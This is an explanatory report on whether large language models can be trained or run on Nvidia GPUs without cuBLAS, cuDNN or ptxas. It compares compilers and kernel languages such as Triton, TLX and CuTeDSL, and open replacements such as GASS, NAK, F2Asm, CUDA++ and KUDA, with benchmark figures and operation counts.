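TVM was built to run trained models, and developers still mainly use it for that. Its guide to library calls still describes these calls as a way to make "deploying models" more efficient. TVM has also included tools for computing gradients and updating weights, so a developer could in principle use it to compile a training step. But most developers train in PyTorch or JAX, which have their own compilers, and no major AI company appears to have reported training a large model through TVM.

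TIRx could contribute to training in a more limited way. In the MLC example, the compiled kernel accepts PyTorch arrays directly, so a PyTorch program could call it for individual operations and leave everything else to PyTorch. Fast matrix multiplications would be useful in both the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The attention results cover less of this work. TVM's developers calculated the speeds by counting 4 × B × H × S² × D operations, for B sequences of S tokens and H heads of size D. This formula counts only the two matrix multiplications in the forward pass, and training would also need a fast attention kernel for the backward pass.

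## What Nvidia's math libraries supply in training

To train a model without cuBLAS and cuDNN, a developer needs a fast substitute for every operation in a training step. The backward pass of attention is the hardest to replace.

### The operations in a training step

Most large language models are transformers, which stack dozens of nearly identical layers. PyTorch's *CUDA-Free Inference for LLMs* lists the operations in a layer of Llama 3. The layer multiplies each token's vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each query with the keys of other tokens, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. The layer multiplies the result by another weight matrix, and a feed-forward block then expands each vector, applies an activation function and shrinks the vector again. Smaller operations in between normalise the vectors and encode each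 token's position.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. Each multiplication by a weight matrix in the forward pass requires two matrix multiplications in the backward pass. One computes the gradient of the weights, which is how much the model's error changes with each weight, and the other computes the gradient that the layer below needs. An optimiser such as Adam then uses the weight gradients to update the weights.

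| Stage | Operation | What usually does it | Can a compiler generate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weight multiplications | cuBLAS | Yes, often a little slower |
| Forward | Attention | cuDNN or FlashAttention | Yes, but experts write the fastest kernels by hand |
| Forward | Normalisation, position encoding, activation | Kernels from TorchInductor or XLA | Yes |
| Backward | Two multiplications for each forward one | cuBLAS | Yes, often a little slower |
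| Backward | Gradients of attention | cuDNN or FlashAttention | Yes, but this is the hardest kernel to make fast |
| Backward | Gradients of the small operations | Kernels from TorchInductor or XLA | Yes |
| Optimiser | Weight updates | The framework's own kernels or generated ones | Yes |
| Between GPUs | Exchange of gradients, weights and activations | NCCL | Partly |

FlashAttention is a family of open-source attention kernels that began outside Nvidia. The table describes common practice, which can vary with the compiler. XLA replaces some library calls with generated kernels, and TVM calls the libraries only on request.

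NCCL moves data between GPUs, over Nvidia's NVLink connections inside a server and often over InfiniBand between servers. In training, it adds up the gradients that different GPUs computed. If the model is split across GPUs, it also passes weights or activations between them. Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code, unlike that of cuBLAS and cuDNN, but the library still needs CUDA. A compiler can handle some of this communication inside its own kernels. *TLX* (Guan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication in which some groups of threads communicate with other GPUs while the rest keep calculating. This could replace NCCL for one operation, but a training cluster also needs software that works out how its GPUs are connected and plans the exchanges among all of them.

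### Where the arithmetic goes

A layer of width d represents each token as d numbers. Standard attention has four d × d weight matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward block has one matrix that expands the d numbers to 4d and another that reduces them back to d. The layer therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights in these matrices. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so the weight multiplications take 24d² operations per token in the forward pass.

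The cost of attention also depends on the sequence length, s. For each token, the kernel compares a query with s keys, which takes 2sd operations across all the attention heads. Adding up the s weighted values takes another 2sd, for a total of 4sd. With s and d both equal to 8,192:

| Part of the forward pass | Operations per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight multiplications, 24d² | 1.61 billion | 86% |
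| Attention, 4sd | 0.27 billion | 14% |

This count assumes standard attention, a hidden layer of width 4d and no saving from a causal mask, which limits each token to the ones before it. A kernel that skips the masked half of the scores lowers attention's share to about 8 percent. Longer sequences raise that share, and without a mask, attention needs more arithmetic than the weight multiplications when s exceeds 6d, or 49,152 tokens in this example. Real models differ slightly from the formula. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, has 13d² weights per layer instead of 12d², based on the matrix shapes PyTorch lists.

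In the backward pass, the weight multiplications double to 48d². Attention more than doubles, because fast kernels don't store the table of scores. They recompute it in the backward pass, then do four more multiplications of the same size to get the gradients. That makes five multiplications instead of two, or 10sd, which matches the count in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026). Over both passes, the weight multiplications account for 84 percent of the total in the example and attention for 16 percent.

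The optimiser adds very little arithmetic. Adam takes perhaps a dozen operations per weight in each step, while the matrix multiplications take six operations per weight for every token in the batch.

### Why small operations still take time

An activation function does little arithmetic, but a separate kernel for it has to read a large array from the GPU's main memory and write another one back. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens in the example above, the hidden layer contains 8,192 × 32,768 numbers, or 537 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so the kernel moves about 1.07 gigabytes. This takes at least 0.13 milliseconds on a B200, which can move about 8 terabytes per second.

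The multiplication that produces the hidden layer needs 4.4 trillion operations, which take about 2.9 milliseconds at 1,500 TFLOPS. If the activation function needs ten operations per number, it does 0.06 percent as much arithmetic as the multiplication but takes nearly 5 percent as long. A layer contains several steps like the activation function, each with its own backward pass.

Fusion removes much of this memory traffic in every layer and every training step. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* reports that merging a matrix multiplication with the activation that follows it saves about 88 megabytes of traffic each time.

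Open compilers already handle operations limited by memory bandwidth, such as softmax, well. In a PyTorch comparison, a Triton softmax kernel and one written in CuTeDSL, a lower-level Nvidia language, both approached the maximum memory bandwidth of a GB200 as the inputs grew. Nvidia's libraries therefore matter mainly for matrix multiplication and attention.

### The all-Triton inference test of 2024

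In September 2024, PyTorch published a test in which Triton kernels did all the computation in the forward pass of two language models, Llama 3 8B and IBM's Granite 8B Code. TorchInductor generated the kernels for the small operations. The developers wrote their own Triton kernel for matrix multiplication and tuned it separately for each of the four weight shapes. For attention, they used an existing Triton kernel from AMD. The baseline used cuBLAS and cuDNN.

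The Triton versions generated text at 0.76 to 0.78 times the baseline's speed on an H100 and at 0.62 to 0.82 times on an A100. Timings of individual kernels on the H100 show where Llama lost time:

| Kernel | Triton (microseconds) | cuBLAS or cuDNN (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value multiplication | 25 | 21 |
| Attention | 13 | 8 |
| Output multiplication | 21 | 17 |
| Feed-forward expansion | 84 | 83 |
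| Feed-forward reduction | 58 | 42 |

The developers considered five Triton attention kernels. Two produced incoherent text, one failed to compile, and a fourth did not yet work with `torch.compile`. They noted that a kernel that performs well in a benchmark may still need a lot of work before a real model can use it.

PyTorch called the result "CUDA-free", but that label applied only to the kernels. Triton still ran ptxas to produce the machine code, and Nvidia's driver loaded it. The test is also weak evidence of training speed. The models generated text for two prompts at a time, so each multiplication had only a few rows and spent most of its time reading weights. Training multiplies thousands of rows at once and depends much more on the Tensor Cores.

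Triton has since become a normal choice for inference. According to van Lunteren and Ringlein (2026), vLLM's all-Triton attention is now the default for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on Nvidia GPUs older than Hopper. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* describes replacing nearly all the forward-pass kernels in 8-bit versions of the Qwen3 models with Helion kernels. Neither project includes a backward pass.

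### Matrix multiplication on newer chips

The weight multiplications in the backward pass are ordinary GEMMs with different shapes, so forward-pass results are a reasonable guide to them. *AutoKernel* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents that optimise kernels, reports that Triton's matrix multiplications run at 80 to 95 percent of cuBLAS's speed.

Handwritten kernels do better. In March 2025, Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, released 16-bit and 8-bit matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell that ran at or near cuBLAS's speed. A year later danielvegamyhre (2026), a programmer working in CUDA and PTX, reached 87 to 99 percent of cuBLAS's speed on a B200 with MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. TVM's TIRx kernels performed similarly.

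These kernels need much more manual control than ordinary Triton allows. TLX, an open-source extension of Triton developed mainly at Meta, adds some of that control by letting programmers choose which warps load data, which run the Tensor Cores and when they wait for each other. The rest of the kernel remains ordinary Triton code. Guan and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication this way in about 200 lines, and it ran at close to the speed of PyTorch's standard operator library on both a GB200 and an H100. They report that production systems already use TLX kernels for large-scale training.

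### The backward pass of attention

Attention is difficult to run efficiently on Blackwell because the Tensor Cores have sped up more than other parts of the chip. In the forward pass, computing softmax's exponentials can take as long as the matrix multiplications, so a fast kernel must do both at once. The backward pass also runs short of memory beside the Tensor Cores. Two of its five matrix multiplications accumulate results over many steps, and in a typical kernel those results fill half of that memory. The other three share the remaining half, and each must wait until the kernel has finished with the previous contents.

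Ordinary Triton handles attention badly on Nvidia's recent chips. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates custom kinds of attention from a few lines of Python, originally produced only Triton kernels. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, these once reached about 80 percent of the speed of FlashAttention-3 on Hopper chips, but only about 60 percent after both improved. On Blackwell, the gap to cuDNN was much larger. PyTorch's developers then added a second backend that uses FlashAttention-4, which is written in CuTeDSL. On a GB200, it was 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as the Triton version in the forward pass and 1.85 to 2.3 times as fast in the backward pass, where it sometimes beat cuDNN.

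The developers also used the new backend to train Llama 3 70B for 1,000 steps on 64 H100s, and the loss ended at about 3.7, the same as in a comparison run. This is evidence that the gradients are accurate enough for training. However, the Triton version runs on a wider range of chips and can train extra parameters inside the attention formula, such as a learned bias.

TLX offers a way to get this speed with an open compiler. Stashuk and colleagues, of Meta and Colfax Research, wrote an attention kernel in TLX and compared it with FlashAttention-4 on a B200. They began with FlashAttention-4's schedule and changed the softmax. Kernels normally subtract the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials within range, and must rescale earlier results whenever a larger score appears. For attention without a mask, the new kernel never has to rescale because it subtracts the same fixed number throughout,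 which cancels out in the final division. The kernel also saves the reciprocal of the divisor so that the backward pass doesn't normalise every score again.

| Pass | FlashAttention-4 (TFLOPS) | TLX (TFLOPS) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, no mask | 1,508.1 | 1,704.5 | +13.0% |
| Backward, no mask | 1,163.5 | 1,285.1 | +10.4% |
| Forward, causal | 1,186.8 | 1,168.6 | −1.5% |
| Backward, causal | 947.7 | 1,023.7 | +8.0% |

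These are averages over six sequence lengths from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens. The causal rows matter most for language models. In a separate test without a mask, the TLX kernel's backward pass ran at about 999 TFLOPS and cuDNN's at 732, although the TLX figure is partly an estimate.

The speed comes with lower accuracy. The relative error in the query gradients reached about 1.5 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for FlashAttention-4. Both kernels passed the researchers' accuracy test, but the test used random data and did not involve training a model. An open compiler can produce a backward pass as fast as Nvidia's, but the researchers had not released the code for this one when they wrote the draft.

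A library can also be slow because it was designed for a different model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) trains a Qwen model with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of others. cuDNN's sparse kernels were designed for the arrangement of heads in DeepSeek's models, so using them required padding that left 52 of 64 head slots empty in the forward pass. For sequences of about 64,000 tokens, the forward and backward passes together took 219.8 milliseconds with cuDNN and 164.5 with the paper's own Triton kernels. Faster data loading and a kernel for part of the backward pass, written in CuTeDSL, which depends on an Nvidia compiler, then cut the time to 106.4 milliseconds and made training of the full model about 7 percent faster.

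None of these tests measures a complete training run without cuBLAS and cuDNN. The operation count in the earlier example allows a rough estimate, assuming that weight multiplications and attention run equally fast with Nvidia's libraries. If weight multiplications ran at 95 percent of cuBLAS's speed and attention matched cuDNN's, training would run at about 96 percent of its normal speed. Ordinary Triton on Blackwell might plausibly reach 85 percent for the multiplications and half speed for attention, which would slow training to about 76 percent of normal. The 76 percent figure may be optimistic, because attention usually takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

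### CuTeDSL as a fourth choice in TorchInductor

TorchInductor's autotuner could choose among Triton, CUTLASS and cuBLAS for a matrix multiplication, and in 2026 PyTorch's developers added CuTeDSL to these options. CuTeDSL lets programmers write kernels in Python with the same building blocks as CUTLASS. It compiles about as quickly as Triton, whereas the CUTLASS option runs nvcc for every candidate kernel, which makes it slow to try many of them.

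Besides the language, the new route relies on Nvidia for kernels and for a model that helps choose among them. TorchInductor sends a description of the multiplication to `cutlass_api`, a kernel library that Nvidia maintains, which may return hundreds of suitable kernels. An Nvidia performance model called nvMatmulHeuristics then estimates their speeds and keeps five by default. TorchInductor compiles these and times them against the Triton and cuBLAS versions. Nvidia describes the same model as a core part of how cuBLAS chooses its kernels. For multiplications from the training of Llama 3 405B on an H100, 16 of the model's suggestions reached 96 percent of the speed that an exhaustive search found, in about 150 minutes instead of more than 700.

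| Choice | Source of the kernel | What turns it into PTX |
|---|---|---|
| Triton | TorchInductor's open templates | Triton's open compiler |
| CUTLASS | Nvidia's open C++ templates | Nvidia's closed C++ compiler |
| CuTeDSL | Nvidia's kernel library, plus kernels that PyTorch adds | Nvidia's CuTeDSL compiler |
| cuBLAS | Nvidia's closed library | Nvidia, usually before release |

The CuTeDSL compiler is not open source. According to Nvidia's *FAQs*, the example programs have a permissive BSD licence, but the package that contains the compiler is under Nvidia's own licence, with restrictions similar to the CUDA toolkit's. The compiler produces PTX, which ptxas then assembles, so a user who switches from Triton to CuTeDSL depends on a second Nvidia compiler in addition to ptxas.

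On a B200, the largest gains over the faster of the existing choices were:

- 1.73 times for 16-bit (BF16) multiplications, on matrices with 8 to 64 rows.
- 1.78 times for MXFP8, on medium-sized matrices.
- 1.6 times for Nvidia's 4-bit format, on matrices with up to 256 rows.

Small matrices like these are typical when a model generates text. In a full inference test, CuTeDSL reduced the latency of Llama 3.3 70B by up to 6.5 percent, and most other gains were smaller. Training normally uses matrices with thousands of rows, and on large matrices CuTeDSL was generally about as fast as the existing choices. PyTorch reported no training results, so there is little evidence so far that CuTeDSL speeds up the weight multiplications in training.

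### Nvidia's early access to hardware

PyTorch's developers also chose CuTeDSL to help support future chips. In *A CuTeDSL GEMM Backend for PyTorch Inductor*, a talk from Meta, Patel says that users expect `torch.compile` to give them fast matrix multiplications without manual tuning, and that this is getting harder on chips like Blackwell. Nvidia's engineers can work with new chips before outsiders can, so CuTeDSL should support new chip features sooner. Because Nvidia maintains the kernel library, TorchInductor can get new kernels without changes to its own code.

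The history of attention kernels on Blackwell supports this argument. cuDNN had fast kernels early, while FlashAttention-3 did not run at all because it used Tensor Core instructions that Blackwell had dropped. But the delay for developers outside Nvidia can be short. Hazy Research said its kernels, including a backward pass close to cuDNN's speed, took a few weeks with the new chips. A group like this can write a handful of kernels quickly, but a library has to cover many more shapes and number formats.

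Nvidia's engineers helped add Blackwell support to Triton too, so early access doesn't explain why CuTeDSL should benefit more. Nvidia acknowledged at the time that matrix multiplications with a short shared dimension still used the chip poorly. How soon each compiler supports a new chip depends partly on where Nvidia assigns its engineers, which PyTorch's developers don't control.

For users, the new backend is convenient and carries little immediate risk. They install Nvidia's packages and add `NVGEMM` to a list of backends. If CuTeDSL is slower or doesn't support an operation, TorchInductor uses another choice, and users can remove `NVGEMM` from the list. When PyTorch introduced the backend, it needed a Blackwell or later chip and could not yet fuse a multiplication with the operations after it. In August 2026, Nvidia's *CUTLASS 4.7.0* (2026) still described CuTeDSL as a beta.

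The larger risk is to Triton's templates, the open alternative to CuTeDSL. PyTorch's developers chose CuTeDSL partly because Nvidia would do much of the maintenance, and they expect it to replace the older CUTLASS route on new chips. If they also came to rely on it instead of Triton's templates, users who left it out would fall further behind with each generation of chips. At present, leaving CuTeDSL out should only slightly slow the weight multiplications of a training run. It slows attention more, because the FlashAttention-4 kernels need Nvidia's compiler and the TLX kernel that outperforms them is not yet public.

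## Compilers that produce Nvidia machine code without ptxas

Several projects outside Nvidia can produce SASS without running ptxas, and in October 2026 one engineer used such software to run a 35-billion-parameter language model. Each project supports only some chips or does only part of ptxas's work, and none appears to have been used to train a large model.

### What a substitute has to supply

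A substitute for ptxas has to choose the instructions, allocate registers, schedule the instructions and set their timing fields, encode each instruction in 128 bits, and write a binary that the driver will load. On consumer Blackwell chips, the timing fields take up 21 of the 128 bits, according to the documentation of *basalt*, a Python package that checks those fields for mistakes.

The binary contains more than instructions. Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* explains that a cubin is an ELF file, the format of ordinary Linux programs, with a symbol table and some Nvidia-specific sections. The kernel must also read its arguments from where the driver puts them. In Doubleword's vector-addition example, the addresses of the three arrays are at positions `0x160`, `0x168` and `0x170` of a small constant memory. A compiler that assumed other positions would produce a kernel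 that read the wrong data.

### GASS and Triton's kernels

*An LLVM-based Open-Source Compiler for NVIDIA GPUs* (Yan, Wang and Chu, 2022) presents GASS as the first open-source compiler to target SASS. GASS turns LLVM IR into machine code for Nvidia's Volta, Turing and Ampere chips, and has about 14,000 lines of code built on LLVM 12.

GASS supplies all four parts. Its scheduler uses instruction timings that the researchers measured by running small test programs on the chips. After assigning registers, GASS sets the barriers and stall counts and can then write a cubin.

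To test GASS, Yan and colleagues used Triton to generate matrix multiplications for a V100, a Volta chip, with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit running totals. They compiled the kernels both with GASS and with LLVM's PTX backend followed by ptxas 11.4. The GASS versions were 3% faster on average than the ptxas versions with each of two tile sizes.

Much of that speed came from a step called if-conversion, which increased throughput by 23 percent. It replaces short branches with instructions that take effect only when a condition is true. This leaves fewer jumps in the kernel, so the scheduler can reorder instructions more freely. GASS's own scheduler added 5 percent over LLVM's standard one.

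This is the most direct evidence that outsiders can match ptxas on code from one of the three compilers. But it covers only matrix multiplication on one chip, and the researchers had designed their scheduler for that kind of kernel. Hopper and the data-centre Blackwell chips have Tensor Core instructions that differ from that chip's. Triton now writes these into the LLVM IR as fragments of PTX, so a modern version of GASS would have to translate PTX as well.

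### NAK, the compiler in Linux's open graphics software

NAK is the compiler inside NVK, the open-source Vulkan driver that TVM could use to avoid Nvidia's compilers. Both are part of Mesa, the collection of graphics drivers that most Linux systems use. Phoronix's *Rust-Written NAK Compiler Merged For Nouveau/NVK In Mesa 24.0* reported that NAK joined Mesa after about half a year of development and became the default for Turing and later GPUs. Unlike GASS, NAK has to compile whatever games and other Vulkan programs send it.

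NAK's developers have kept up with new chips with some difficulty. Ekstrand, NVK's lead developer, said in the talk *Nouveau/NVK Update* (2025) that Blackwell brought the largest change to the instruction set since Turing. One contributor got a Blackwell card in March 2025 and Ekstrand got one in May. A third contributor never got one and worked from the output of Nvidia's disassembler. The developers also had to wait for Nvidia to publish header files for Blackwell, which uses a completely new layout for the record that launches a computation. NVK still passed the official Vulkan 1.4 tests on Blackwell by 1 August. Around the same time, the developers extended NVK to Kepler, a generation from 2012 with two different instruction encodings.

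Ekstrand reported that Nvidia had also given NAK's developers the real instruction timings for Turing and later chips. Previously, the developers had worked out only worst-case figures. A new scheduler that runs after register allocation reduced the estimated number of cycles by 14 percent. Another scheduler, meant to save registers, was still awaiting review. Since Mesa is open source, other compiler writers can now use the same timing data.

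NVK's Tensor Core support accepts 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers and can add up results in 32 bits. Herbst lists the main reasons why its speed in the benchmark described earlier rose from 20 percent of that of Nvidia's Vulkan driver to as much as 92 percent:

| Change | Gain in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Correct the fast-memory setting, so that two groups of threads fit on a processor instead of one | 100% |
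| Make memory barriers cover one group of threads instead of the whole GPU | 50% |
| Let load and store instructions do more of the address arithmetic | 5% |

If these gains multiply, they make the benchmark about 3.15 times as fast, which accounts for most of the improvement. The largest gain came from a setting that the driver gives the chip when it launches a kernel. Programs from a correct compiler can therefore still run slowly if the driver launches them with the wrong settings.

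NAK is further from being usable for training than these percentages suggest. Herbst's list of number formats does not include bf16, which developers commonly use for training, or 8-bit floating point. Herbst's example operations multiply matrix tiles as small as 16 × 8 × 16, whereas a single `wgmma` instruction on an H100 can handle 64 × 128 × 16. The percentages are also relative to Nvidia's Vulkan driver, which was slower than CUDA in the llama.cpp tests.

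The operating-system side has few developers. Ekstrand named three people who had done most of the work on Nouveau, none of them full-time, and said "we're barely keeping the lights on". The Blackwell support also used Nvidia's firmware from the r570 driver series (airlied, 2025, *nvk*).

### Encoders learned from Nvidia's binaries

In August 2026 Gai released F2Asm, the assembler mentioned earlier that learns from existing cubins. It pairs each instruction's disassembled text with the original 128 bits and learns a separate rule for each type of instruction. Each bit of the machine code is the XOR of certain bits in the register numbers and other values, so it is 1 when an odd number of those bits are 1.

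This structure lets F2Asm encode combinations it has never seen. Gai's paper illustrates this with inputs of four bits and codes of eight:

```
seen      1100  ->  10011111
seen      1000  ->  10100101
seen      1010  ->  01100110

unseen    1110  =   1100 xor 1000 xor 1010
                ->  10011111 xor 10100101 xor 01100110
                =   01011100
```

F2Asm reports an instruction with the input `1001` as unsupported instead of guessing, because all three known inputs end in 0 and no combination of them ends in 1. Working from combinations also keeps the stored rules small. Gai reduced 213 million observed instructions to about 155,000 rows of data.

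F2Asm supports Hopper, the data-centre Blackwell chips and Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Gai disassembled and rebuilt 3,225 cubins, and all 3.4 billion bytes of executable code matched the originals. In a separate test, a single encoder worked for five Blackwell targets, so a developer may not need a new one for each chip variant.

The perfect score is weak evidence of performance on new code, because F2Asm was tested on the cubins it had learned from. Gai also tried the Rubin encoder on unfamiliar code from Nvidia's cuTile and the molecular simulation program GROMACS. It recognised 81.5 percent of the cuTile instructions and 85.4 percent of the GROMACS ones, but could fully encode only 4 of the 28 cubins. After learning 1,504 more examples from the other 24, it could rebuild those too. Anyone with suitable cubins can therefore fill gaps easily. Those cubins usually come from Nvidia's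 compilers, so the method depends on Nvidia releasing compiled code for each new generation. For Rubin, Gai used libraries from a preview release of CUDA 13.4.

*EoSS*, a research framework, gets instruction formats from data inside Nvidia's own tools instead. It covers seven generations from Volta to Blackwell, each with 443 to 1,239 types of executable instruction. It can also run these instructions on real chips and measure their timing, which a replacement compiler would need to know.

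An encoder does only the last step of compilation. F2Asm correctly encodes the multiply-add from the earlier fragment, `FFMA R6, R0, R1, R6`, when given its timing fields, but something else has to choose the instruction, assign R6 and set those fields. Gai has left automatic scheduling for future work. It would need timing data for each chip, an analysis of dependencies between instructions, and tests on hardware. Earlier assemblers had similar gaps. MaxAs could schedule code for Maxwell chips, but CuAssembler left the timing to the programmer.

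F2Asm also doesn't yet cover the consumer Blackwell cards or the DGX Spark. *basalt* partly fills this gap, with an assembler and a scheduler for the consumer cards that its developers matched byte for byte against Nvidia's compiler.

### CUDA++ on a DGX Spark

CUDA++ is the most complete replacement so far, and it also runs on a chip that F2Asm does not support. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes how one engineer built it for the DGX Spark by directing AI coding agents. It runs models without the CUDA toolkit, PTX, libcuda, cuBLAS or any other Nvidia user-space software.

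Three pieces of work made this possible. To replace libcuda, Stapleton used the public header files of Nvidia's open-source operating-system module to write a program of about 900 lines that communicates directly with the module. The program reserves memory, sets up a channel to the GPU and submits work as libcuda does.

To work out the undocumented machine code, Stapleton compiled small test kernels with Nvidia's compiler and examined the results, consulted NAK's source code, and ran experiments on the chip. When the agents didn't know an instruction's exact arithmetic, they tried different models of it until one reproduced every output bit for bit.

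CUDA++ also has to launch kernels, which it does by sending the GPU a list of commands in the same order that NVK, Mesa's Vulkan driver for Nvidia GPUs, uses. It builds the launch record itself. Much of the groundwork therefore came from Mesa's developers.

Stapleton reports these milestones, all from 2026:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 September | The first kernel runs on the chip |
| 2 October | The numerical tests are complete, including sums, 148 load and store kernels and nine mathematical functions |
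| 21 October | CUDA++ serves a 35-billion-parameter language model |
| 22 October | A public test kernel returns 1,048,576 correct values out of 1,048,576 |

To check correctness, Stapleton tested each of the nine functions, such as exponentials and logarithms, on all 2³² possible 32-bit inputs, nearly 39 billion calculations in total. The language model's output was identical to an exact reference calculation on the CPU. The process running the model had no CUDA libraries loaded.

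CUDA++'s own test programs reached 115.14 TFLOPS on the Tensor Cores and read memory at 195.1 gigabytes per second, about 71 percent of the 273 gigabytes per second that Nvidia specifies for the machine. Both are the highest rates in tests that stress one part of the chip, so a real model will usually run below them.

Memory speed matters most when a model generates text for one user. The model on the Spark was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *DGX Spark*, a guide on Nvidia's developer forum, reports results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of the same size and type. With Nvidia's tools, it ran at 13.3 tokens per second, which rose to 48.6 with 52 added kernels compiled for Blackwell. This model uses about 3 billion weights per token, or 3 gigabytes in an 8-bit format. At 195.1 gigabytes per second, CUDA++ could read them at most 65 times per second. It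 therefore has enough memory speed to compete in principle, but this calculation doesn't show how fast its kernels run a model.

Nvidia's compiler served as a reference during development, though the finished software doesn't use it. Anyone repeating the work for a new chip would probably want an Nvidia compiler for that chip too. Stapleton calls the project a clean-room replacement, meaning it doesn't copy Nvidia's code, and releases it under the permissive MIT licence. A company might still want legal advice about the CUDA licence's ban on reverse engineering.

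Stapleton says CUDA++ still needs Nvidia's operating-system module, for which a substitute is in progress. It also needs Nvidia's GSP firmware, because the chip checks the firmware's signature. A published list gives the features that Stapleton has yet to prove.

The larger limitation is that CUDA++ ran only inference, on one small desktop machine. Training would also require a backward pass and an optimiser, and training on a cluster would require a replacement for NCCL. The Spark's chip also lacks the B200's `tcgen05` instructions, so anyone moving CUDA++ to a data-centre chip would still have to work out the most important instructions.

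### KUDA

In December 2026 Chinese technology media reported on KUDA, a software layer with a CUDA-like interface. It is part of EwokOS, an operating system that Zhu Mingming, founder of the smart-glasses company Rokid, has been writing as a hobby since 2018. 新智元's *英伟达护城河塌了？* (2026) enthusiastically presents KUDA as an open-source substitute for CUDA. 字母榜's more cautious *祝铭明八年搓出KUDA，真能击穿英伟达的护城河吗？* (2026) notes that KUDA has only about 5,000 lines of core code and cannot compile PTX at run time, while CUDA has thousands of functions.

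KUDA may not replace ptxas. According to 新智元, it runs Nvidia's native machine code on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board for robots and cameras. Neither article identifies the compiler that produced this code. If Zhu Mingming used Nvidia's tools to compile the kernels in advance, KUDA replaces the software that loads and launches kernels, but not ptxas.

On a Jetson with 8 gigabytes of memory, KUDA generated 100.52 tokens per second with a 1-billion-parameter model. On the same board under Linux, llama.cpp generated 65.66 and Nvidia's TensorRT Edge-LLM 67.92. Across the models tested, KUDA was 10 to 48 percent faster than TensorRT Edge-LLM. The tests changed the operating system, driver and kernels together, so they don't measure the quality of the machine code on its own.

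Another result depended mainly on memory. A 4.6-gigabyte version of Google's Gemma ran at 21.95 tokens per second under EwokOS but failed to load under Linux. EwokOS uses about 330 megabytes after start-up, compared with roughly 1.5 gigabytes for Linux, and lets the CPU and GPU share one copy of the weights. Saving memory this way is an advantage on an 8-gigabyte board but would matter little on a training server.

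KUDA also runs on Qualcomm and Broadcom chips, and the same model file worked on the Jetson and on a Qualcomm Adreno 690. 字母榜 notes that these results come from tests, not products, and that one person maintains almost the whole project.

### Could Triton, XLA or TVM use any of these?

| Project | Chips | Tensor Cores | Speed against Nvidia's tools | Nvidia parts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
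| GASS | Volta, Turing, Ampere | Yes, tested on a V100 | 1.03 times ptxas for matrix multiplication | Driver |
| NAK | Graphics cards from Kepler to Blackwell | Yes, for 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating point | 70 to 92% of Nvidia's Vulkan driver in one benchmark | Signed firmware on recent GPUs |
| F2Asm | Hopper, data-centre Blackwell, Rubin | Encodes their instructions | Not applicable, as it does not generate kernels | Compiler, disassembler and driver |
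| CUDA++ | DGX Spark | Yes | 115.14 TFLOPS and 195.1 GB/s in its own tests | Operating-system module and signed firmware |
| KUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, plus Qualcomm and Broadcom chips | Not reported | 1.10 to 1.48 times TensorRT Edge-LLM on small models | Unclear, possibly the compiler |

GASS appears to be the only project in the table with published results for kernels from Triton, XLA or TVM. Yan and colleagues drew all three as possible sources of input, but tested only Triton. He and Yoneki also started with Triton kernels in their scheduling experiment, but they edited machine code that ptxas had already produced.

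The main obstacle is the input format. Triton and XLA produce PTX, but NAK takes NIR, Mesa's own IR, and Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* states that its developers don't use PTX. F2Asm takes SASS with the registers and timing already set. CUDA++ also avoids PTX, so it probably can't accept Triton's output without a new front end.

TVM is the closest to being able to use one of these compilers, since its Vulkan target already produces SPIR-V, which Mesa converts to NIR. For Triton or XLA, someone would have to write a translator from PTX or LLVM IR to a form that one of the compilers accepts. The translator and compiler could then be added to XLA through its common interface for Nvidia's compilers.

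A link of this kind would be easiest on the consumer Blackwell cards and the DGX Spark, because their Tensor Core instructions resemble the Ampere ones, which NAK already supports. On an H100 or B200, the translator would also have to handle the much larger `wgmma` and `tcgen05` operations, and NAK would need new code to generate them well.

### What AI agents change

Stapleton's dates suggest that AI agents have greatly reduced the work of building a narrow replacement for ptxas. One engineer took CUDA++ from its first kernel to a 35-billion-parameter model in 25 days. NAK took about half a year to enter Mesa, and its developers were still adding schedulers in September 2025.

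The comparison somewhat favors CUDA++, because the 25 days exclude the work before the first kernel and the agents could consult NAK and NVK, which had taken other people years. CUDA++ also had to run only a known set of kernels on one chip, whereas NAK has to compile any valid Vulkan program for many chips. Zhu Mingming's eight years on EwokOS don't indicate the effort required either, since most of that work went into an operating system.

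The task suits AI agents because a computer can check nearly every step. An agent can propose an encoding, compare it with the output of Nvidia's compiler, run the kernel and find out within seconds whether the answer is right. Gai designed F2Asm so that an agent can run the training process for a new chip, read the list of failures and decide what to fix next.

Writing kernels also takes less work than it used to. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Anthropic's model took about three days to get a language model's prompt processing running on AMD's chips. Anthropic said such work had previously taken up to 12 months. Its model wrote almost all the kernels. This is evidence about the effort of replacing a vendor's library kernels, which a company leaving ptxas might also want to do, and not about replacing the assembler.

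A general compiler would still be a much larger project than CUDA++. It would have to accept any kernel that Triton or XLA produces, keep register use low and produce code that runs nearly as fast as ptxas's on each generation of chip. Agents could test millions of kernels against ptxas to find mistakes and time the results to find slow code. No one has published a compiler built this way that handles arbitrary PTX for an H100 or B200.

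Agents also can't remove delays like the wait NAK's developers had for Blackwell cards and header files. The same project for a data-centre chip would need access to a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and to several such servers to test training across a cluster.

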